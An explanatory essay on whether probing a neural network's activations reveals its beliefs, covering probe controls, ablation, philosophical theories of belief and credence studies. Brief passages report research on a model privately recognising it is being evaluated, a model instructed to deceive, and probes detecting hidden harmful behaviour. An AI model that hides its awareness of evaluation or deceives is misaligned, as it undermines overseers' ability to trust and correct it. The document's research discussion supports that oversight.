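# Does decoding a neural network's internal features show what it believes?

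## How probes read a network, and why decoding is not yet belief

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, using numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. These steps produce many intermediate values. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what information those values carry, and decoding is one of its standard methods. A researcher trains a small classifier, or a more elaborate tool, to predict a property from the values, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence is true. When the prediction succeeds, researchers often write that the network "knows" the property or "believes" the sentence.

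In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a tool that translates the internal activity of Claude, Anthropic's language model, into English text. They write of cases in which Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", but they also grant that "the model's true belief is unobservable". These statements are consistent only if the first reports an inference. The inference goes from a pattern of numbers to a content (this is a test), and from the content to an attitude (Claude takes this to be a test). Either step can fail, and a successful decoder does not by itself guarantee either.

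### Layers, activations and the residual stream

Current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives an example in which one common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions into each position's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The vector for "bat" might start with traces of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal meaning once attention has brought in "baseball" from earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability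 for every token that could come next.

Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives, rather than overwriting that vector. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and most decoding work uses activations taken from it. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one position while the network processes one input. Because updates accumulate, the stream can contain information that an early layer added but no later layer uses.

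### What a linear probe computes

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model registers that a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher collects a few thousand sentences, labels each one 1 (past) or 0 (not past), runs them through the model and saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer, for instance at the last token. The probe has one weight for every number in the activation, which together form the vector $w$, and a constant $b$. It computes

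$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and adds a constant. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that $p$ can serve as the probability of "past tense". For example, if the activation is (2, −1), the weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the constant is −1, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probe outputs about 0.82.

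Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares the probe's outputs with the labels and adjusts $w$ and $b$ in small steps to reduce the error. The language model's weights stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on sentences not used in training. The vector $w$ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe classifies everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$ as "past". A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron, can have a curved boundary instead.

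A successful probe thus links a direction inside the network to a property of the text, and interpretability papers have used the word "feature" for both. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples. In one well-known paper, "early layers contain features like edge or curve detectors", which puts features inside the network. In another, a feature is something like "the color red, a left-facing curve, or a dog snout", which puts them in the picture. Philosophers call the internal pattern that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. If "feature" names only the vehicle, then a probe supplies a candidate feature, the direction $w$, and it is a further hypothesis that the researcher's label correctly names the content.

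### Why a high score is cheap

A probe is itself trained, so a strong enough probe can learn to compute what the researcher wants to credit to the network. This argument is nearly conclusive for language models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformer language models map different input texts to different activations. They found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six models, and built an algorithm that recovers the exact input text from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that only one input therefore fits a given set of activations, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

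A decoder can calculate any property that follows from the input by first rebuilding the text from the activations. For example, if the prompt contains a twelve-digit number, the digits determine whether it is prime. A decoder with enough computing power could therefore find the answer from the first layer's activations, where the model has done little more than convert tokens to vectors. The decoder would do all the arithmetic. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) warn that, given a lossless encoding and enough training data, a sufficiently expressive probe can learn any task.

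The main reason to prefer linear probes is that a weighted sum is too simple to compute something like whether a twelve-digit number is prime. A linear probe can still memorise, and Hewitt and Liang found a way to measure how much. They used ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and their main task was part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They called the difference between a probe's scores on the real task and the control task its selectivity.

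| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On real tags, the three probes score almost the same. The random tags show that the large probe could have reached most of its score by memorising alone, and that even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Which layer seems to represent parts of speech better also depends on whether we compare accuracy or selectivity. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the first makes the word's identity easier to pick up.

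Another baseline from the same period is a network with random weights, which Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed alongside trained networks in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. When they reduced the probe's training data, the untrained network's score fell far below the others. This fits the idea that the probe was memorising answers, because random weights still preserve information about the input word, and a probe with enough examples can memorise the rest. Learning a general rule takes fewer examples. If an untrained network can match a trained network's score, that score is not evidence of anything the trained network learned.

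Both baselines are open to dispute. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.5 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although other results in the paper pointed the opposite way. It argues that a control score need not come from the probe alone, since the activations may also help with the random task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes replacing accuracy with a measure that also penalizes the probe's complexity, so that a property counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

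Researchers still run controls on probes, and the controls have become more specific. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations, when transplanted from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will lead to success on a task. Activations from earlier positions in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper focuses on beat this control.

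### Removing and altering what the probe found

A probe can pass every such control while the network makes no use of what it reads. To find out, a researcher has to interfere with the computation. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, the researcher deletes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction,

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

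and lets the network carry on from $\tilde{h}$. The old probe is now blind, because $w \cdot \tilde{h}$ is zero for every input. If the network's output gets worse, the deleted part was probably contributing. This kind of removal is called ablation. Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead, and activation patching copies a component from the run on one input into the run on another, to see whether the second output shifts towards the first.

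Ablation can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses the deleted information, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere. A clumsy deletion can also damage neighbouring information, changing the output even when the network doesn't use the information that was targeted. *Refit the Probe* (2026) suggests one remedy, which is to train a new probe after the deletion and check whether it can still find the property.

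*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows that the features most aligned with a truth probe can differ greatly from those that most affect a network's answers. Google's Gemma-2-9B, under instructions to deceive, judged factual statements "True" or "False". The researchers split its activations into thousands of candidate features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with an existing truth probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. The top features on the two lists overlapped by only 11 to 14 percent. Ablating shared features flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6 percent, and ablating random features flipped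 1 percent.

The contrast was weaker than in the headline figures when the researchers ranked features on half of the data and ablated them on the other half. Ablating the shared set flipped 12 percent of answers, and ablating the probe-only set flipped 8.5 percent. The flips also did not make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way, so the ablation pushed answers towards "False" regardless of whether the statements were true. A feature can therefore affect an output differently from how its label would lead one to expect.

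A network can also use information that a probe decodes poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that a probe could read accurate counts from the objects' final-layer activations, but these had no effect on the model's answer. The objects' middle-layer activations decoded poorly but did affect the answer. The layer where a probe scores best can therefore differ from the layer where the network counts. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe on Chameleon-7B was right every time at all 32 layers, but traces the strongest causal effect to a single early layer.

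Current advice follows from results like these. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend control tasks, the simplest adequate probe, scores for every layer, not just the best, repeated runs, and a causal test before anyone says that a model uses a property. They treat a probe mainly as a source of hypotheses. They also defend probes for detection, where it hardly matters whether the model uses the property, because an alarm needs only a reliable correlate. In one experiment, simple probes almost perfectly separated inputs that triggered a model's hidden harmful behaviour from those that did not.

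### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists had a version of this dispute earlier. They train linear classifiers on patterns of brain activity from scanners, and many inferred that if a classifier can decode some information from a pattern, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) called this inference the "decoder's dictum" and argued that it is false.

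The best defence of the dictum is that other brain areas plausibly read a pattern as a linear classifier does, by summing its parts with different weights, so what the classifier can read, the brain can read. Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning that they exploit any difference that separates the conditions, whether or not the brain does. Their most telling example is a scanner study in which a classifier decoded visual motion with 86 percent accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65 percent from V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Failure to decode can also mislead. Decoders could not recover the identity of faces from areas of the macaque brain where recordings of single neurons show a strong representation of it. Ritchie and colleagues argue that even a decoder that predicts behaviour does not justify the dictum,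 since a region may carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

Some of this criticism is about the limits of brain scanners. A scanner averages over patches of tissue more than two millimetres across, coarser than the columns of cells that code for the orientation of a line, whereas researchers can record every activation in an artificial network exactly. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that precise interventions let interpretability researchers avoid some pitfalls that neuroscientists face. But the stand-in argument has a close counterpart in AI. The next layer of a transformer also begins with weighted sums of the residual stream, so a linear probe finds what that layer could read. The probe cannot show whether the layer does read it, and measuring the activations better does not help.

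### Four gaps between decoding and belief

A network may contain information it doesn't use, like the count in the final layer of the image models. A state that affects nothing is a poor candidate for a belief on almost any account of belief. This is the gap that interventions address most directly.

Researchers may misdescribe what a probe decodes. A probe for parts of speech may be detecting how common a word is, because the two are correlated. The error can also be subtler. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded a binary representation of numbers from their decimal features, which was possible because the two schemes, though different, map systematically onto each other.

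A network may also represent a proposition without believing it. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that believing that the house is on fire is quite different from intending to bring it about, though the proposition is the same. A model continuing a novel in which a house burns down needs some internal state with that content. An accurate probe for "the house is on fire" might respond the same way to the novel, a news report and a character's lie.

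The last gap is between what a model uses and what it reports. A state may shape what a model does without appearing in its answer or written reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim to have found such a state in Claude. Asking the believer, the most familiar way to check a belief, is of little help here.

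## What an internal state must do to count as a belief

Even if a probe passes every control and decodes "it is raining" from a household robot's activations, the robot may not believe that it is raining. Functionalism, the best-known account of what else belief requires, holds that a state is a belief because of its functional role: what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. On this view the material doesn't matter, so a state of a silicon chip could be a belief just as a state of a brain could.

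### Belief as a role

A person normally comes to believe that it is raining after seeing drops on the window or a weather report, and stops believing it after seeing a dry street. The belief combines with others in inference. Someone who also believes that rain makes the steps slippery will conclude that the steps are slippery now. The belief also guides action, but only together with a desire. An adult who wants to stay dry and a child who wants to get wet can both believe it is raining, but only the adult takes an umbrella.

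David Armstrong, in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), defined a mental state as primarily a state of a person "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". But a belief brings about particular behaviour only in combination with desires, and a desire only in combination with beliefs, so defining each by its effects seems circular. David Lewis showed how to avoid this circle in "Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications" (1972), where he compares mental terms to the letters in a detective's account of a murder. The detective says that X, Y and Z conspired, that X was once the victim's partner, that Y planted a bomb, and so on. The listeners understand the letters from the story alone, and X, Y and Z are whichever three people fit it.

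Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind. He collects the commonplaces about how beliefs, desires, sensations and behaviour cause one another, joins them into one long sentence $T$, and replaces every mental term with a variable:

$$\exists x_1 \dots \exists x_n \; T(x_1, \dots, x_n;\; o_1, \dots, o_m)$$

The $o$ terms stand for things we can describe without psychology, such as stimuli and bodily movements. If one set of states in a creature makes the sentence true, those states are its beliefs, desires and other mental states. The states only need to come close to making it true, since the commonplaces surely contain some errors.

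On this account, no state can be a belief on its own. If a probe finds a candidate for $x_1$, calling it a belief implies that other states in the network fill the roles of desire and inference. A probe tests whether the state varies with the facts, and an intervention tests whether it affects the output. As researchers usually run them, neither test shows whether the state combines with others to produce new conclusions, which is also part of a belief's role.

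### Representations, dispositions and interpretations

Jerry Fodor was the leading defender of representationalism. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) describes this as the view that a system believes something only if it has an internal state that represents it and plays the right causal role. A representationalist can be a functionalist about that role. But representationalism also requires something inside the system to carry the content, so decoding has more to offer on this account than on any other. A probe could find the state that carries the content, and interventions could show some of what that state does. Finding no such state after a thorough search would count against the claim that the network has the belief, but one failed probe would not, because the network may carry the content in a form that the probe cannot read.

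Dispositionalists deny that belief requires any particular internal state. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a version on which believing something consists entirely in being disposed to act, feel and think in certain ways. For example, someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous is disposed to call them hideous when asked, to refuse to wear them, to recoil at the sight of them, to think less of a friend who buys a pair, and even to put them on to repel a suitor. He argues that personality traits work the same way. Something in the brain makes a person an extravert, but being an extravert consists in a pattern of behaviour and feeling, which a creature with a very different brain could share.

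He supports this with two imaginary friends, Trina and Jordan, who act, feel and reason alike about dungarees but have different internal architectures. If we said that only Trina "believes" dungarees are hideous, we would need another word for what the friends have in common. We would use that word far more often, because it would help us work out which birthday presents to avoid. A dispositionalist can therefore treat a probe only as a predictor of what a model will do, much as a brain scan might predict extraversion. If the model behaved differently from the prediction, its behaviour would determine what it believes.

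Schwitzgebel counts conscious feelings among the dispositions relevant to belief, so it is unclear whether current AI systems have beliefs. He therefore uses the term "belief*" for the same pattern of dispositions without the feelings. A language model has the belief* that P if it would consistently output P when asked, rely on P when it matters to other answers, rarely deny P or its obvious consequences, and keep doing so until it received new evidence. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements and changed its answer to cobalt. He does not attribute a belief* about manganese's neighbours to models of that time, but thinks they probably had one about the capital of France.

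Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has whatever beliefs an observer would attribute to it under the best overall interpretation of its behaviour, which must also assign it desires. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's formula that to believe P is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires in a world where P and one's other beliefs are true. Internal states matter only through what they make the system do. Schwitzgebel notes that on such views even an entity of solid balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow always acted like a believer.

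Under interpretationism, the same behavior can fit different combinations of beliefs and desires. Someone who leaves their umbrella at home may expect a dry day and want to stay dry, or expect rain and want to get wet. Watching for longer narrows the options, but W. V. Quine and Davidson argued that incompatible interpretations could fit all the evidence. The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* applies this to AI: if several sets of beliefs and desires fit an agent equally well, there may be no single set for a decoder to recover. Interpretationists must either accept this or add constraints, such as assuming that the agent is mostly right and mostly rational.

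### Dennett's chess program

Dennett used his best-known example against Fodor in the essay "A Cure for the Common Code?", reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978). A designer of chess programs had criticized a rival's program by saying "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark is useful to an opponent, who can plan to chase the queen around the board. The program has many explicit representations, but no line of code or stored item contains anything like "get the queen out early". The tendency results from everything else the program does.

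A chess program can favor freeing its queen even if none of its internal states represents that attitude. Suppose that the program scores a position partly by how many squares its pieces can reach. A queen can reach more squares than any other piece, so moves that free it will tend to score well. A probe could read the pieces' positions, and perhaps the score, but it couldn't be trained to detect the attitude to the queen, because training requires examples with and without the attitude, and this program has it in every game. A language model could likewise have a standing assumption that shapes all its answers and that no pattern in its activations marks as present or absent.

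Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that an attitude needs its own representation only when it occurs as an episode in a mental process, and that the attitude to the queen never does. A functionalist can also reply that the program's attitude is closer to a habit than to a belief. It guides action, but losing the queen in a hundred games would not weaken it, and it never combines with anything else to yield a conclusion. Dennett's example shows that an attribution can predict behaviour well when there is no matching state to decode, but it is weaker evidence that such attributions describe beliefs in the full sense.

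### Why behaviour can mislead

The opposite worry is that a system could behave like a believer and have no beliefs. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, raises it against a group at Microsoft who had inferred "sparks" of general intelligence from GPT-4's answers. He begins with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. Investigators varied who asked the questions and found that Hans was picking up unintended cues from people who knew the answers. Observing more behaviour was enough to expose Hans, but it would not be enough for Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine, whose memory holds a sensible reply to every possible turn of every possible conversation up to some length. No conversation within that length could reveal that Blockhead only looks up its replies.

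No physical memory could hold Blockhead's table, so sustained good answers from a real model are evidence against a simple lookup, though weaker evidence than the same answers from a child would be. Grzankowski points out that when a child passes a psychological test, we already know that its brain resembles an adult's and has the same evolutionary origin, which rules out strange explanations of the result. We have no such background knowledge about a language model trained on much of the internet, and mimicry is a serious possibility.

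Grzankowski takes his positive proposal from the philosopher Fred Dretske. Suppose that an internal state reliably occurs when ripe fruit hangs overhead, and that a creature learns to reach up whenever the state occurs, because reaching then brings food. According to Dretske, the state now represents the fruit, since the creature uses it because of what it indicates. An engineer builds the corresponding link into a thermostat, but the creature acquires it by learning, and Grzankowski thinks a neural network could acquire one through training. Showing that a network has done so would require evidence that it came to use the state during training because of what the state indicated. Tests on a finished network, such as probes and interventions, usually provide little of this evidence.

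### Concept, proposition and attitude

Lewis (1974) asked how to work out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean, given every physical fact about him. Although nobody has all such facts about a real person, researchers have nearly all the computational facts about a neural network. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes Lewis's problem as a practical goal for AI research. He calls this goal propositional interpretability, which means explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes, such as believing or supposing that something is true, or wanting it to be true.

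Much existing work identifies only concepts. A sparse autoencoder, for example, may list "Golden Gate Bridge" or "sadness" among the features active at a given moment. Such a list doesn't determine which proposition the system represents. In Chalmers's example, if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a complete proposition, like the one about the house on fire, doesn't show whether the system believes it, aims to make it true or merely supposes it for the sake of argument.

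Chalmers also distinguishes dispositional attitudes from occurrent ones. A sleeping person still has the dispositional belief that Paris is the capital of France. When the same person actively judges that France has won more medals than Australia, that judgment is occurrent. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's weights would encode dispositional attitudes and its activations occurrent ones. A probe on activations can therefore detect a dispositional belief only indirectly, through inputs that make the model use it. If a probe for some fact detects nothing during a conversation about cooking, the model may still believe that fact.

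The long-term goal is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a system that would record another system's attitudes as they change. In his short example, a chess player's log lists the goal of winning, then the judgment (with credence 0.8) that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move. The log would have to be selective, because anyone who believes P arguably also believes "P or Q" for every Q, and no log could list all of those beliefs. It would also leave out the attitude that Dennett's designer noticed, unless it recorded standing tendencies as well as active judgments.

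Chalmers acknowledges that probes fall well short of this. A standard probe covers one proposition that a researcher chose in advance, so it cannot detect a thought that nobody expected. Researchers must also train it on examples whose truth they already know. It is unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals, because researchers usually have no independent record of a model's goals to train on. Chalmers also considers the objection that AI systems have no minds and so no attitudes. He answers that researchers can work with "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has when it registers 60 degrees and aims at 70. This lets the programme proceed without settling whether machines think, but it also means that a state needs to do much less to count as a belief.

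### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They begin by noting that the usual ways of finding out what someone believes are hard to apply to a language model. An economist can measure a person's credence by offering bets, but a model cannot receive the winnings and may not care about money. Because a model's behaviour is limited but its activations can be inspected, they propose looking inside it for a representation of truth, meaning some way the model tags sentences as true or false and then uses the tag. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a representation. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

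Accuracy means that what the probe decodes should mostly be true on subjects where we expect the model to have true beliefs. If the decoded states are credences, they should score well under a strictly proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to someone who reports their actual credences. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs explain success better than reasonable but false ones. They also appeal to Davidson's principle of charity, according to which we cannot begin to interpret someone unless we assume they are right about plain matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room. However, we can check accuracy only on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth. A probe might have learned to detect "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to verify online".

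Coherence has two parts. The decoded beliefs should be close to consistent, and the method should work on logical combinations of sentences as well as simple ones. If $p$ is the decoded credence, then

$$p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A), \qquad p(A \text{ and } B) \le p(A)$$

should hold at least roughly. Rewording should make no difference either, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should receive the same value. Standard theories of rational belief require consistency, and a measurement that changes with the wording is a poor one. We would also not know what to say about a model that strongly believed one version and doubted the other. A practical attraction is that coherence can be tested where nobody knows the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the credences for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Yet being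 true in some fictional world is just as coherent as being true, so coherence cannot single out belief either.

Uniformity means that the same decoding method should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If truth lay along one direction for geography and the opposite direction for arithmetic, a probe that needed the subject as an extra input would fail the test. Uniformity matters in practice because researchers want to know what a model believes where they don't know the answer themselves, and a probe tested on cities is informative about medicine only if the representation is the same in both. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that a model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them.

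A representation meets the use criterion if the model tends to draw on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, when determining its output. The criterion reflects the fact that beliefs guide action. In one example, a user is going out in the rain and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher shifts the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, this is evidence of use. The test is hard to apply because the right effect depends on what the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs help both an honest adviser and a liar, even though the two say opposite things.

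These criteria describe a narrower version of the functionalist role. The use criterion covers how beliefs guide action, and the coherence criterion covers part of inference, though a model could also give consistent answers by memorising each fact separately. The criteria barely address response to evidence because they concern a model's beliefs at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave open how beliefs should change as a conversation adds new information. Later work has tested truth directions against several of the criteria, with mixed results.

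### Believing or merely accepting

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief. It might be what the philosopher Michael Bratman calls acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose at hand. Acceptance depends on what is at stake, unlike belief, which follows the evidence and stays the same across contexts. For example, a homeowner with a range of estimates for a renovation may budget for the highest because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. She accepts that figure without believing it, since she would bet on a lower one if a friend offered her an even bet on the final cost.

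The homeowner's assumption guides her decisions, so it meets the use criterion. It has to fit her other planning assumptions, so it meets the coherence criterion within the plan. People make assumptions for practical purposes about every subject, so the uniformity criterion doesn't exclude them. Accuracy seems the most likely criterion to distinguish her assumption from a belief, since the high figure is probably false. But the datasets used to test accuracy consist of settled facts, such as the locations of cities, about which a model has no reason to accept anything other than what it believes.

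Friedman and Duede also argue that current probes are far too coarse to make the distinction, and that researchers should study behaviour across many contexts instead. This is less convincing, because the gap is in the datasets rather than the method. A researcher could hold the evidence for a claim fixed and vary what depends on it, for instance by telling a model in one prompt that a wrong answer would lose someone a dollar and in another that it would kill someone. The state behaves like a belief if the probe's reading stays the same while the model's choice changes, and like an acceptance if the reading changes with the stakes. Uniformity could separate the two if it covered practical contexts as well as subjects. Friedman and Duede themselves call the design of such a dataset a research task, and nobody has shown that it can't be done.

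### One credence behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder varied the stakes in this way, though they measured only behaviour. They tested whether a single number, interpreted as a credence, could predict how a model answers many questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden enemy, and judged whether a certain player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result.

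For each case, the model gave 16 separate outputs. One was a numerical probability, two were judgments on five-point scales, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of those decisions was an ordinary one, such as whether to test the patient, and the other 12 had explicit stakes. These 12 presented four levels of stakes in three ways: as a probability above which to act, as how much worse one kind of error is than the other, or as a bet. A bet that gains $r$ points if the event happens and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the credence is above $1/(r+1)$, so a bet at 2 to 1 has the same threshold as the instruction to act above 33.3 percent.

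Smolin and Wilder then assumed that each case has one hidden credence $z$ and that, given $z$, the 16 outputs are independent of one another. In the version of their model that covers all three ways of presenting the stakes, the chance of acting is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{act}) = \alpha + \beta\,[\operatorname{logit}(z) - \operatorname{logit}(\tau)], \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

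where $\tau$ is the threshold that the stakes imply, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are numbers fitted to the data. A large $\beta$ means that the model switches sharply from not acting to acting as $z$ passes the threshold. If $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is 3, for instance, a credence of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of acting when the threshold is 0.5, and an 89 percent chance when it is one third.

To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ for new cases from the probability judgments alone and used it to predict the decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the probability judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, which is roughly how often the prediction puts two cases in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. The most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, scored about 0.8 to 0.95, while weak models such as Gemma 3 4B scored much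 lower. For the strongest models, predictions stayed accurate even when the formula was fitted on two domains and applied to the third. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. Weaker models often needed a higher credence to act when the same choice was presented as a bet, but this effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

These results count against Herrmann and Levinstein's claim that betting methods don't work on language models. The bets were hypothetical, but the strongest models treated them almost exactly as they treated equivalent instructions. For an interpretationist, this is close to direct evidence of belief, at least for questions of this kind. Schwitzgebel's belief* also looks more plausible for these models than for the ones he tried in 2025.

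The study gives only limited help in distinguishing belief from acceptance. The hidden number rises and falls with the facts of each case, as one would expect of a belief but not of a blanket assumption such as "treat everyone as ill". In the formula, however, the decision depends only on the difference between a credence term and a threshold term. A model with a credence of one half and a threshold of one third will choose the same way as it would with a credence of two thirds and a threshold of one half. For a believer, higher stakes should move the threshold and leave the credence alone, but the decisions cannot show whether this happened or the credence itself moved. To find out, one could ask the model for a probability in the middle of a high-stakes decision, or read the state directly with a probe.

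A good fit also does not show that the network contains one state corresponding to $z$. All 16 prompts contained the same description of the patient, so two separate mechanisms, one for probabilities and one for decisions, could both respond sensibly to the patient's age and blood pressure. Their outputs would then agree without either mechanism using the other's result. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether belief requires a particular internal state, and say that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything. Their method does give decoding a better target. A researcher could train a probe to predict $z$ instead of whether the patient is actually ill, then change the state it finds to see whether all 16 answers shift together.

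### Word prediction and belief

Murray Shanahan gives the best-known sceptical argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He writes that a language model on its own doesn't really know anything, because at bottom it only predicts sequences of words. When we ask it who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow that question in the kind of text it learned from. Shanahan accepts everyday talk of what a model "knows", just as he accepts saying that a watch "thinks" it is noon. But he argues that belief in the full sense requires the ability to check claims against the world and revise them, which a bare model lacks.

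Herrmann and Levinstein answer that the argument confuses a system's goal with its method. Training rewarded the model for predicting words, but keeping track of what is true may be a good way to predict them. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for having descendants, yet we track the truth about many things. This defeats the claim that word predictors cannot have beliefs, but it doesn't answer Shanahan's demand for contact with the world, which is also part of the functionalist role. That demand has become easier to meet since 2022, because models now work as agents that run code, read the error message and try something else. It still rules out attributing a belief to a bare model on the basis of a decoded sentence.

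Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations, and whether they have the stable dispositions to act that belief and desire require. On the first question, they side firmly with the defenders, arguing that models meet the requirements of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. These theories variously require that an inner state carry information, cause behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. On the second question, they find the evidence suggestive but inconclusive. Coding agents pursue a goal through many steps and revise their plans when a test fails. But the goal comes from the user, an agent typically starts each session from nothing, and small changes in a prompt can change what a model does.

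They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and they sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, which depends on which entity the beliefs belong to. The second is that the model's beliefs may stay stable while its statements vary, so that an inconsistent answer is evidence of lying rather than of having no beliefs. This second reply requires a measure of belief independent of the model's statements, because otherwise a defender could explain away any contradiction as a lie. A probe could provide that measure, but only if there were already good evidence that the state it reads behaves as a belief should.

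## Marr's levels applied to a network trained on Othello moves

Researchers can most easily collect evidence that an internal state behaves as a belief should when they can write down the network's entire subject matter. Othello-GPT is a small transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The rules determine the true board after any list of moves, so researchers can check every probe reading and every prediction. They have argued about the network since 2022, partly because they have treated answers to different questions as competing answers to the same one. The vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis separate those questions.

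### Three questions about a cash register

Marr (1982) illustrates what he calls the computational level with a cash register in "The Philosophy and the Approach", the first chapter of *Vision*. An explanation at this level covers what the register computes and why. It computes addition because the rules of addition are the ones we want for combining prices. Buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the items nor sorting them into separate piles should affect the total, and returning an item should cancel its price.

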